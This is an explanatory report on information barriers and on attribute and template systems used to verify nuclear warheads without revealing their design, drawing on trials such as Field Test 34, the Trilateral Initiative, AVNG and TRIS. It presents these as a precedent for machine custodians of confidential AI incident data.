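# Information barriers in nuclear warhead verification as a precedent for machine custodians of AI incident data

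## Why would rivals let a machine see a secret and report only yes or no?

An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that lets a machine measure a secret object and show an outside observer only an agreed answer, usually pass or fail. Governments and weapons laboratories have built such systems since the 1990s so that one state could check another's nuclear warheads without learning how they work. Some are fairly mature, but no treaty has yet used one, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's guide for future negotiators.

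The host owns the warhead and must protect its design. The inspector must be convinced that the host's statement about the warhead, its declaration, is true. The declared item is typically a closed container that the host says holds a warhead or part of one. Confirmation means deciding whether the item is what the host says it is. A hoax item is a fake that the host presents as genuine. Hosts have a reason to cheat, since a state that got a hoax item through the process would keep a real weapon and take credit for destroying it.

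### What the radiation reveals

The plutonium and highly enriched uranium in warheads emit neutrons and gamma rays, which a detector can pick up from a few metres away. Each isotope (a variant of an element with its own number of neutrons) emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. An inspector can therefore use a gamma spectrum, a count of the rays arriving at each energy, to tell weapons plutonium from other radioactive material.

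The inspector can also learn much more than the host wants to reveal. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) reviews the British verification programme for the British Pugwash Group, a network of scientists concerned with arms control. It explains that a full high-resolution spectrum taken from one or two metres would reveal the isotopic content and geometry of the fissile material. By moving the detector around, the inspector could also work out the composition and thickness of the non-nuclear parts. Shielding does not prevent this, because whatever the rays pass through affects the heights of the peaks and the shape of the background. Neutrons provide further information, since weapons-grade plutonium emits about 60,000 per second per kilogram and weapons-grade uranium only about one. In a large enough mass, a single spontaneous fission can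 start a chain reaction lasting up to a millisecond, which fast electronics can follow.

Anderson and colleagues consider whether the host could instead share only a harmless part of the spectrum. They report that staff at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, the British warhead laboratory, took the general view that "If it's useful, it's too sensitive to give away." The staff thought sharing a few regions might be possible but ruled out the range between 630 and 670 kiloelectronvolts, which contains the information on plutonium isotopes.

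Two separate rules limit the machine to a yes or no, and one of them is national secrecy. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual argument for secrecy, which is that details such as a weapon's ratio of yield to mass, or the methods for making it small, would help others build or improve a bomb faster. A rival who could model the weapon precisely might also make the owner less confident in its own deterrent.

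The other rule is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states undertake not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" other states to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article II, states without such weapons undertake not to seek or receive that help. Neither article mentions information, but Anderson and colleagues report a widespread reading that inspectors may not pass on any design information they pick up. They also report a stricter reading, held by the United Kingdom, that inspectors must not obtain such information at all.

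Read literally, the ban on assistance applies when the inspector comes from a state without nuclear weapons. Anderson and colleagues think it logically extends to international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Between two nuclear powers, national secrecy seems to be the main reason to withhold design data. The attacks of September 2001 hardened the British position further, because such data might reach terrorists through anyone, whatever their nationality or credentials.

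### How much confidence access buys

Long before anyone built an information barrier, the US government measured how much classified information inspectors would see without one. Between June and October 1967, the Department of Defense and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran Field Test 34, which rehearsed how Soviet inspectors might monitor the destruction of American weapons. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo reconstruct the test from its declassified final report in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The inspectors, nearly all of them serving American officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry, examined 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. The organisers set four levels of access. At each level, they recorded how often inspectors correctly identified an item as real or fake, and how many pieces of classified information were exposed over the whole test.

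| Access | What inspectors could do with each item | Correct calls | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Examine the exterior, weigh and measure | 48% | 34 |
| Second | Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 68% | 41 |
| Third | Also take photographs, neutron counts and gamma spectra | 75% | 60 |
| Highest | Also study X-ray plates | 80% | 112 |

At the lowest level, the inspectors did worse than if they had called everything real, which would have been right 40 times out of 72, or 56 per cent. The last step up, to X-ray plates, raised the score by five points and nearly doubled the number of secrets exposed. All 52 extra disclosures came from inspecting the weapons themselves.

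These figures depend partly on how the test was set up. The organisers made no attempt to hide classified information, so a careful host would have exposed less. They also designed one of their four types of fake to go undetected even at the highest level of access, so the 80 per cent reflects their choice of fakes as well as the inspectors' skill. The trade-off between secrecy and confidence is hard to dispute, though. The final report concluded that inspectors would need complete access to be reasonably certain, and that restrictions tight enough to protect the secrets would leave them with "very low" confidence.

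In Field Test 34, inspectors also analysed the recovered uranium and plutonium in the host's laboratories, where the host had rigged some of the samples and equipment. At one plant, staff remotely adjusted a mass spectrometer to overstate the share of uranium-235 in half the samples by two per cent. Inspectors caught seven of 187 such deceptions, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or a laboratory worker made a mistake. Three professional scientists from one of the plants, who performed the operations themselves, caught none of the twelve they faced. Being able to operate an instrument was evidently little protection against deception when someone else controlled its readings. The final report recommended that inspectors have complete control of the equipment and materials, preferably in their own laboratories.

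In 1989 the Soviet Union allowed a much more open measurement of a warhead. It wanted a treaty to limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but the United States held that nobody could adequately verify such limits. To show otherwise, the Soviet Union invited five American scientists aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. They came through the Natural Resources Defense Council, a non-governmental organisation, against the wishes of their own government. They placed their own germanium detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a cruise missile's warhead, with the launcher casing in between, measured for about 20 minutes, and kept the full gamma spectrum.

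The reading clearly showed the peaks of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Gamma rays from the decay of uranium-232 indicated that the uranium had come from reactor fuel, and the weak signal from uranium-238 indicated that it was highly enriched. According to Cliff and colleagues, most analysts think this single reading revealed neither sensitive design information nor the warhead's yield. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, suggests that this was why the two sides settled on one reading. A series of readings at different distances might have let the visitors distinguish the warhead's two stages and estimate the gap between them.

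Openness did not bring complete certainty either. Anderson and colleagues mention a suggestion that the object was not a warhead at all, which a spectrum showing fissile material cannot by itself refute. Measurements from farther away revealed less. A Soviet neutron detector on a helicopter, passing the ship at 30 and 80 metres, found and located a neutron source on board but could not identify the type of weapon. The experiment had no follow-up, and Cliff and colleagues doubt that a government would allow it today.

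### The barrier and its vocabulary

An information barrier is meant to allow a measurement like the one on the *Slava* without revealing what that one did. The detector may collect the full spectrum, but the data stay inside the equipment and only the agreed answer comes out. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, includes both parties' needs in the definition. The technology and procedures must keep the host's classified information in and help to assure an accurate assessment of what the host has declared.

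Each party then checks the equipment. In certification, the host satisfies itself that the equipment is safe to use near a warhead and leaks nothing. In authentication, the inspector satisfies itself that the equipment works as agreed and that nobody has tampered with it.

Writers use "authentication" for checks on two different things, the equipment and the warhead. Tolk applies it to the equipment. In the British programme, as Anderson and colleagues describe it, it means gaining reasonable confidence that a closed container holds enough fissile material, in pure enough form, to probably be a weapon, which is a modest version of confirmation. Kowitt and colleagues use both senses in one article, referring to an "authenticated object" and also to authentication as a check for hidden modifications to a device. The distinction matters because an inspector can be sure of the equipment and still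 doubt the warhead, or the reverse.

The machine can check a declared item in two ways. It can test for an attribute, which is an agreed property that the item must have, such as a plutonium isotope ratio below a set limit. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked with attributes in their Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. The machine can also compare the item with a template, which is a stored secret measurement of a reference item that both sides have accepted as genuine.

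None of this removes the conflict of interest between host and inspector. According to Kowitt and colleagues, once a barrier is in place, the parties no longer argue over access to the warhead but must instead satisfy themselves that they can trust the device that measures it.

### Where arms control stands

Negotiators have managed without information barriers so far because American treaties with the Soviet Union and then Russia mainly counted missiles, submarines and bombers. They dealt with warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules. Mayhew and colleagues connect this with the treaties' purpose of preventing a surprise first strike. A warhead in storage cannot be used in one. These delivery vehicles are also large enough for satellites to help count them, and an inspector can check one without learning how a warhead works.

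New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty of this kind. It capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 but did not count stored, tactical or retired ones. Sobhan (2026) reported in *New START*, for the broadcaster DW, that when the treaty expired in February 2026, the two countries were left with no limits on their arsenals for the first time in decades. Russia had offered to observe the numerical limits for one more year, without verification. According to *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply to the offer before the deadline.

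In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. The statement also gave no timetable for the dialogue, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

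No current treaty would need an information barrier, but a future one probably would. Mayhew and colleagues expect the next stage of arms control to account for warheads themselves and possibly to reduce them, which would make satellites less useful and inspections more intrusive. Errors also matter more as arsenals shrink. One or two hidden warheads make little difference when there are thousands, but they could be decisive in a world that has supposedly eliminated them all.

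No arms control agreement has yet verified the dismantlement of a warhead. South Africa comes closest to an exception. After it gave up its weapons programme, it let IAEA inspectors go anywhere at any time to reconstruct what it had done. A state giving up its whole arsenal can accept such openness much more easily than one that means to keep some of its weapons.

### A machine custodian for AI incident data

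A machine custodian is a computing system that holds rivals' confidential data and releases only agreed answers, in place of a person or organisation that all of them would have to trust. For AI incidents, the data would be records of what an AI system did when it failed or was misused, what its users asked of it, and what its developer knew at the time. A company or state may have good reasons to keep such records from its rivals, who may have equally good reasons not to take its word for what the records contain.

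In the warhead case, too, the owner will not show the evidence, the rival will not accept a bare declaration, and a machine between them is allowed to give one short answer. Engineers and negotiators have worked for some thirty years on what each side would need to know about that machine before relying on it.

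## How does an attribute system turn a secret measurement into a pass or a fail?

An attribute system measures a declared item in detail, calculates a few agreed properties from the data and shows only whether each one meets its limit. Engineers have taken the method furthest for plutonium. In the Trilateral Initiative, Russia and the United States looked for a way to let the IAEA monitor plutonium from weapons programmes while keeping its shape, mass and composition secret. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists the three attributes the parties agreed on. The item must contain plutonium, its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be below 0.1, and its plutonium mass must exceed an agreed threshold.

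The ratio separates plutonium made for weapons from most other plutonium. Plutonium-240 builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor, and the ratio in "reactor-grade" material is about 0.25, according to *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* (Johnson, 2000). Johnson, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States, also explains what makes an attribute usable. It must help distinguish the items an agreement covers from those it excludes, and equipment must be able to measure it in a reasonable time. Its existence must not be secret, or negotiators could hardly discuss it.

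### From gamma rays to an isotope ratio

The ratio comes from high-resolution gamma spectrometry. A gamma ray that stops in a cooled germanium crystal produces an electrical pulse in proportion to its energy, and an analyser sorts the pulses into a spectrum. Plutonium-240 has few useful peaks, and all of them lie close to peaks of plutonium-239. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, prefer a group near 640 kiloelectronvolts. Plutonium-239 has peaks there at 640.0 and 645.9, plutonium-240 has one at 642.4, and americium-241, which forms as plutonium ages, has one at 641.5. Software separates the overlapping peaks and calculates the ratio R:

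R = (C240 ÷ g240) ÷ (C239 ÷ g239)

Here C is the number of counts in an isotope's peak, and g is the number of rays one gram of the isotope emits per second at the peak's energy. The peaks have nearly the same energy, so the container and the detector affect them almost equally, and the effect cancels out.

Shielding absorbs a much larger share of gamma rays at lower energies. At 150 kiloelectronvolts (keV), 0.3 millimetres of lead absorbs half the rays, while at 600 keV it takes 5.2 millimetres. In a test at the European Commission's laboratory in Ispra, Italy, two millimetres of lead in front of a small plutonium sample made the low-energy peaks too faint to evaluate easily, but the group near 640 keV remained usable. Staff at the British warhead laboratory had refused to share this part of the spectrum, but an attribute system can use it because the spectrum stays inside the machine.

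However, the rays in this range are weak. Johnson explains that measuring the ratio to within one per cent would take too long, so the designers of the American system accepted that a reading might be off by perhaps ten per cent.

Gamma rays are a poor measure of plutonium's mass because plutonium absorbs its own radiation. At 600 kiloelectronvolts, 2.4 millimetres of plutonium metal halves the intensity, so the detector mostly picks up gamma rays from the outer layer. Göttsche and Kirchner cite an American system that estimated a minimum mass from gamma rays alone. It estimated 290 grams for a solid ball containing 2,230 grams of plutonium-239. For the same reason, the measured isotope ratio describes the surface, which is misleading if the composition varies inside.

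### From neutrons to a mass

Neutrons escape more easily. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously and emit about 1,020 neutrons per second per gram, so the rate of spontaneous fission indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. The total neutron count also includes neutrons released when earlier ones split further nuclei and, if the plutonium is an oxide, when alpha particles strike the oxygen.

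A neutron multiplicity counter separates these three effects. It surrounds the container with tubes of helium-3 gas set in polyethylene, which slows the neutrons so that the gas can capture them. Neutrons from one fission arrive close together, while those from oxygen start out singly, so the counter records the total neutron rate and the rates at which related pairs and triples arrive within a few tens of microseconds. The software uses these three rates to solve three equations for spontaneous fission, multiplication and the oxide contribution.

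The neutron measurement gives the mass of plutonium-240, and the system needs the gamma ratio, R, to calculate the total plutonium mass. Ignoring the minor isotopes, the total is the plutonium-240 mass multiplied by (1 + 1/R). For illustration, 150 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.064 give about 2.5 kilograms of plutonium. If the gamma reading were ten per cent too high, the same neutron result would give about 2.3 kilograms, so an error in one attribute causes an error in another.

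The inspector can calibrate the counter with californium-252, a neutron source that reveals nothing about warheads. In a simulation by Göttsche and Kirchner, the detector's efficiency for californium differed by only 3.3 per cent from its efficiency for two kilograms of plutonium. An ordinary storage container had a much larger effect, raising the simulated count rate by a third, mainly because its packing slowed the neutrons and made them easier to detect. The equations also assume that a neutron is equally likely to cause a fission, or to reach a detector, wherever in the item it starts. Göttsche and Kirchner conclude that no quantitative attribute is robust unless the inspector has enough information about the shielding, and the host may regard some of that information as secret.

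### Inside the barrier

Engineers enclose everything that handles the spectrum and the neutron counts. In *Information Barriers*, MacArthur compares a good barrier to several nested shells of moderate strength, arranged so that no single failure reveals a secret.

The outermost layer is a set of shielded metal cabinets, joined by shielded cables, that block electromagnetic signals in both directions. The equipment's movements could also reveal information, because an observer who saw how far the detector stood from the item and knew the count rate could estimate the size of the component inside. *Russian and US Technology Development in Support of Nuclear Warhead and Material Transparency Initiatives* (Bukharin, 2003) describes the American solution, in which the detector stays at a fixed distance and counts for a fixed time while a tungsten iris opens or closes automatically to adjust how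 much radiation reaches it.

Inside the enclosure, separate analysers process the gamma and neutron data and send their results to a computing block, which combines them and compares them with the limits. The Trilateral Initiative design stores programs in read-only memory and measurements in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. It has no hard drives. Langner and colleagues wanted the software to be as small as possible, both to protect the data and to make authentication easier.

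The data barrier sits between the computing block and the outside. It is a simple circuit that lets the agreed bits through in one direction only. The display is a row of red and green lights. *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999) requires that the display be unable to control the detectors.

A separate circuit, the security watchdog, monitors the doors and controls the power. If someone opens a cabinet during a secret measurement, the watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data. It restores the power only after the operators take the system out of its secure state.

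The system can run in two modes. In open mode, the inspector measures unclassified material and sees all the data, including the spectrum. In secure mode, which some engineers call closed mode, the inspector sees only the lights. MacArthur argues that a barrier needs an open mode because one that can never be opened is hard to authenticate. The inspector still has to infer that equipment which worked correctly in open mode will also work correctly in secure mode. To support this inference, the designers let the security circuits and the measuring equipment share only a power supply, so the analysers receive no signal indicating whether the item is secret. This separation is good evidence as long as the equipment matches its drawings.

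Secure mode also made faults hard to diagnose. The United States built two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000, and both had intermittent faults that occurred only in secure mode. Engineers could see no diagnostic information in that mode, so they spent a great deal of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggest giving the host a private display of error codes, with a data barrier to assure the inspector that the host cannot use the display to tamper. The inspector would then have to accept a channel that only the host can read.

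### The demonstration of August 2000

The United States was helping to pay for a storage facility at Mayak in Russia, and Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium stored there came from dismantled weapons. Russia treated the plutonium's mass and isotopic composition as secret, so American laboratories built the second prototype to test for six attributes. They showed it to Russian officials at Los Alamos in the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, which Avens, Doyle and Mullen (2001) describe in a paper of the same name.

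| Attribute | Condition for a pass | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Characteristic peaks stand out from the background by five standard deviations | Gamma |
| Isotope ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 | Gamma |
| Mass | More than 500 grams of plutonium | Neutron and gamma |
| Age | Last chemical separation before 1 January 1997 | Gamma |
| Absence of oxide | The neutron and gamma signs of oxide do not both appear | Neutron and gamma |
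| Symmetry | Each of eight detector banks counts within 15 per cent of the average | Neutron |

The designers set the limits for political as well as physical reasons. The American definition of weapons-grade plutonium is public, but the Russian one is secret, so they chose a ratio of 0.1, which is based on neither. They based the mass limit on a fact the United States had already declassified, that all its plutonium weapon cores contain at least 500 grams. They took the date in the age test from an agreement that kept plutonium produced from 1997 onwards out of weapons. The system finds the age by comparing plutonium-241 with the americium-241 it decays into.

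The designers could find no radiation measurement that proves plutonium is metal, so they looked for two signs of oxide: an excess of single neutrons and a gamma peak at 871 kiloelectronvolts. Neither sign is conclusive, because other light elements can also produce extra neutrons and nitrogen can produce the peak. Johnson reports that the team had to set the limits for these signs by measuring samples of metal and oxide. The team also tried to detect gallium, which weapon makers add to plutonium metal, but gave up when its equipment could not clearly detect it even in pieces known to contain it.

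With the Russian visitors present, the Americans started the system, measured the background and calibrated the detectors. In open mode they measured two unclassified sources, an asymmetric array of plutonium metal plates rich in plutonium-240 and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure mode and measured a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The Russians chose one of the unclassified sources, the oxide, to be measured again in secure mode, to see whether the lights would match the earlier result. Finally, the Americans showed that an attempt to breach the barrier shut the system down. They then switched everything off and let the visitors examine the equipment up close.

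The pit passed, and Avens and colleagues report that the demonstration released no secret information. White (2012) reports in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* that the measurement took about an hour. The demonstration was strong evidence that a host could certify such a machine and use it on a real weapon component, since the American authorities had done both.

The demonstration gave the inspector's side much less. White notes that the Americans documented the system as if Russia were going to authenticate it. The Russians watched it run and looked at it afterwards, which is far less thorough than checking its circuits and code. They could compare the lights with known contents only for the two unclassified sources. The programme did not include a fake designed to pass, a uranium component or a complete warhead.

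The system was never used at Mayak. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* (Yan and Glaser, 2014) explains that Russia decided to store only plutonium that it had already converted into unclassified forms, which made it impossible to verify that the material had come from warheads. Other countries adopted the method. China completed a system for the same six attributes in 2011, and Britain and Norway jointly built a simpler one that used only gamma rays.

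### How the Trilateral Initiative ended

The Trilateral Initiative avoided the question of whether an item was a warhead. Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for the initiative, recalls the choice in *The Trilateral Initiative* (2008). The parties could have limited themselves to unclassified material or tried to verify that items were warheads of a stated type. They chose instead to accept classified forms of plutonium without trying to establish that these were warheads or warhead parts, because they thought this was difficult but achievable.

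By November 2001, Russia and the United States had nearly agreed on a model verification agreement. But the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that the initiative was part of, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. In 2002 the parties ended the initiative and declared it a success, leaving each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. Their working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification.

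That judgement came seven years before the initiative's own design was fully built. The Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov was to build the machine, called AVNG, and finished it under a separate agreement with the United States. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes three days of tests there in June 2009. The machine stood in a secure area, so the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere, followed the work by telephone and watched each morning's video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to wave at the camera at particular moments. They also handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's recording.

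AVNG tested for the three trilateral attributes, with a mass limit of two kilograms. It recognized unclassified contents by grooves in the container, so the operators could fill in a groove to make it treat a test source as secret. They measured sources of 1 and 3.5 kilograms with a ratio of 0.07, a 1-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.25, and an imitation that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights showed the correct result every time. The operators also opened a door during a secure session, pressed the emergency stop and cut the mains power, and each time the machine shut down as designed.

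The tests were fairly easy, however. Only the 3.5-kilogram source should have passed all three attributes, and the operators measured it in open mode. Their one secure measurement used the source with a ratio of 0.25, which should fail on both ratio and mass, so the observers never saw a full set of green lights in secure mode. The laboratory had also made a source with a ratio of 0.10 and a mass of two kilograms, exactly on both limits, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list it among the runs. The builders had tested the limits before the visitors came, according to *Testing the AVNG* (2010).

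### Errors close to a limit

An item on the limit is a hard test because every measurement has some random error. Suppose that the limit for the ratio is 0.10, that the errors follow a bell curve, and that the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 0.01, which is about the ten per cent that Johnson mentions. An item with a true ratio of 0.06 is four standard errors below the limit and will fail about three times in 100,000. An item at 0.095 also meets the condition, but it is only half a standard error below the limit and will fail about 31 per cent of the time.

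Raising the limit makes both an honest host and a cheating one more likely to pass. The table shows the chance of a pass under the agreed limit of 0.10 and under a more lenient limit of 0.11.

| True ratio | Chance of a pass, limit 0.10 | Chance of a pass, limit 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 99.997% | Over 99.999% |
| 0.095 | 69% | 93% |
| 0.105 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.250 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

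Longer or repeated measurements reduce both kinds of error. Averaging four independent readings would halve the standard error and cut the failure rate at 0.095 to about 16 per cent, but showing the inspector four separate answers would hint at how close the item is to the limit. Adding attributes makes a genuine item more likely to fail, because it must pass them all. If each of six attributes independently failed one genuine item in 100, about six per cent of genuine items would fail at least one.

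In the 2000 demonstration this hardly mattered, because American weapons plutonium is far below 0.1 and reactor-grade plutonium is far above it. Johnson warns that a limit closer to either would occasionally produce wrong answers, and regards the choice between false passes and false failures as partly political. A false failure is also hard to investigate, because the data that would explain it are secret and the machine may already have erased them.

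### What a pass leaves open

Even a flawless pass shows only that a container holds plutonium with the agreed properties. Johnson gives the example of a planned US plant for taking weapon cores apart. The plutonium it produced would be weapons-grade, plentiful and old, and possibly metallic, so only a test of its configuration could tell it from an intact core. The 2000 system's configuration test required symmetry to within 15 per cent, which a plain cylinder of plutonium could meet.

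The mass limit is looser still. The United States has declassified the statement that four kilograms of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive. That amount could be divided into seven items that each exceed the 500-gram limit. A higher limit would reduce this problem, but it would reveal more about the design and cause more genuine items to fail when shielding lowers the reading.

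A hoax item might imitate the radiation with other materials. In *On the Uniqueness of Nuclear Warhead Signatures*, Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024) ask separately whether only a warhead produces a given spectrum of gamma energies and whether a fake could reproduce the timing of a warhead's neutrons. The IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where both work, describes the general question as "still unanswered" in *Nuclear Warhead Authentication Based on Gamma and Neutron Emissions*. AVNG's imitation source provides little evidence on it because the source's gamma energies did not match plutonium's.

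Uranium is a larger gap because the main gamma rays of uranium-235 are so low in energy that a container or the warhead itself can absorb them, and uranium emits too few neutrons for passive counting. Bukharin reports that in 2001 nobody had a usable attribute for highly enriched uranium that relied on its own radiation. Researchers tried looking for traces of uranium-232, which mark uranium enriched from reprocessed reactor fuel, but some Russian material may not contain them. Equipment can also fire neutrons into the item and count the fissions they cause, but the result depends on the item's shape and what surrounds it, which the inspector doesn't know. Göttsche and Kirchner judged in 2014 that methods for uranium were far behind those for plutonium.

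Defenders of attributes can reply that the method needs no stored secret. Users of a template have to keep it safe between inspections, and they also have to know that the reference item was genuine, which is called the initialisation problem. Bukharin points out that an attribute system avoids both difficulties, and Yan and Glaser add that inspectors can check it against unclassified standards. The designers came to insist that the equipment store no classified data. In 1998, MacArthur and Whiteson still assumed in *Information Barrier Functional Requirements* that it might archive some, but by October 1999 their requirements for the American demonstration ruled this out.

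The reply is convincing for stored plutonium, where the aim is to keep weapons material from returning to weapons and its exact origin matters less. It is weaker for intact warheads. Attributes replace the stored secret with a published limit, and Bukharin considered finding a meaningful limit that doesn't reveal the design the most serious problem. Attributes also cannot identify the type of weapon, so a host could present one type as another. Bukharin expected attributes to be used first, for fissile material, and thought templates might later work better for dismantling warheads.

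## How does a template system compare a warhead with a secret reference?

A template system checks whether a declared item gives off the same radiation as an accepted reference item. It does not work out how much plutonium the item contains. The parties choose the reference item, measure it with the machine, and store the measurement as the secret template. When the host later presents another item of the same declared type, the machine measures it, compares the result with the template behind an information barrier, and shows only whether the two match.

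Sandia built the main example, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), between 1999 and 2001. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) traces the method to domestic use at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American nuclear weapons. Staff there had used a Sandia instrument since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in sealed containers. TRIS had to do the same job without letting foreign inspectors see the spectra.

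### From a spectrum to a match

TRIS uses a sodium iodide crystal about five centimetres across. Such crystals are cheap and rugged, and they need no cooling. But they separate gamma energies roughly 15 times less sharply than germanium, according to Kiernan and colleagues (1997), in *Interim Technical Report on Radiation Signatures for Monitoring Nuclear-Warhead Dismantlement*, a study by three American weapons laboratories. The loss of sharpness matters less here because the method compares the shape of the whole spectrum, which also depends on the materials around the plutonium.

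The machine first measures the background and sets its energy scale with two peaks from a built-in thorium source. It then measures the item, sorts the counts into 17 broad energy channels and subtracts the background. The template consists of the remaining counts and their uncertainties. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, lists the energy groups (16 in this version) and how far a genuine item may stray from the template in each. Some of them are:

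| Energy (keV) | Main contribution | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 172–198 | Uranium-235 | 1% |
| 198–230 | Uranium-237, which varies in plutonium | Left out |
| 350–390 | Plutonium-239 | 1% |
| 600–711 | Americium-241, which varies in plutonium | 20% |
| 936–1,090 | Uranium-238 | 1% |
| 2,480–2,750 | Uranium-232, which varies in enriched uranium | 30% |

To compare the item with the template, the machine calculates a reduced chi-square, which in its standard form is:

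χ² = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (M − T)² ÷ σ²

M is the item's count in one energy group, T is the template's count, and σ is the expected error, which combines random counting error with the allowance. The sum covers all the groups compared, and n is roughly the number of groups. A result of 1 means the differences are about as large as the expected errors, and a result of 4 means they are typically twice as large. TRIS reports a match if the result is below 4.

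Suppose the machine compares 14 groups and counting errors are negligible. If an item is five per cent off in one group with a one per cent allowance, and is off by exactly the allowance in each of the other 13, the result is (25 + 13) ÷ 14, or about 2.7, and the item passes. If it is five per cent off in two such groups, the result is about 4.4 and it fails. A five per cent difference in the americium group would add almost nothing, because the allowance there is loose. Loose allowances keep ageing warheads from failing, but they also let a forgery differ most from the reference in those groups.

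### The red side and the black side

The processor consists of two physically identical computers in a welded steel case. One, called the red side, handles the spectrum and the template. The other, the black side, handles the keypad and the display. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes in it. During a measurement they can exchange only numbered codes. The black side displays a fixed message for each code, so a fault on that side alone cannot reveal a spectrum it never received. Longer data, such as keys and check values, can cross the plate only before the red side has measured an item or read a template.

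The host supplies the equipment because the designers prioritized protecting the host's secrets over convincing the inspector. Dividing the hardware and firmware this way makes the host's certification easier, but the inspector still has to check a machine that the host provided.

The first design also had two gaps, which Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010) describe in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*. The analyser that recorded the spectrum was outside the protected case, and the software check did not cover the data in one programmable chip. The team fixed both in a new prototype, which they ran on a test source in the laboratory. The latest version puts the red and black sides in separate enclosures, according to Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*.

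### What the trials showed

The published version of Yan and Glaser's review, *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015), cites trials at Pantex that used TRIS's predecessor. That instrument ran on a laptop, and its only information barrier was a display that showed nothing classified. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) summarises the results for this instrument and two others. All three could clearly distinguish types of weapons and components, but identifying an individual item was very difficult.

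In another series at Pantex, staff moved weapons and parts past a fixed detector in a corridor at about six kilometres per hour. Kiernan and colleagues report that even a few seconds of data showed excellent agreement with the reference spectrum for the same type and relatively poor agreement with those for other types. Researchers at the Oak Ridge laboratory developed a system that can also fire neutrons into an item. Yan and Glaser report that it distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test, apparently without an information barrier.

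A template must also keep matching the same object. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times with their own 12-channel system. They set the pass limit so that random error would fail a valid item about once in 1,000 tries, and the ball passed every time. Warheads of the same type would vary more than a single ball does, because of manufacturing tolerances and age. Tewell concludes that finding a workable tolerance would take a large number of both like and unlike items.

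These results are good evidence that templates can sort genuine items by type, but weaker evidence that they can detect cheating, because a hoax built to match a template would be much harder to catch than a real weapon of another type.

### Why a template can be stricter than an attribute

The argument that templates guard against cheating better than attributes do is mainly logical. Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000), in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*, argue that an attribute limit has to cover every design in the agreement, and the two sides have to discuss it openly. Both requirements tend to widen the limit, so objects other than weapons can meet it. With a template, the parties negotiate only the method of comparison. The exact values stay inside the machine, and each type of weapon has its own template, so the tolerance can be tight.

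A 600-gram cylinder of old weapons-grade plutonium metal could pass all six tests in the American system of 2000. It should not match the template of a core with several times as much plutonium in a different shape and container.

Templates can also use properties too secret to appear in an agreement. Kane and colleagues suggest moving a narrow-view detector along a container to measure the size and position of the parts inside. No state would publish a limit on those dimensions, but a machine could compare them with a template without revealing them. A forger would then have to imitate both the radiation's energy spectrum and how the radiation varies along the object.

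The advantage extends partly to uranium, which has been difficult for attribute systems. A template can include whatever uranium signal escapes, and nobody has to agree on what that signal should be. When other materials absorb too much of it, the inspector needs an active system such as Oak Ridge's.

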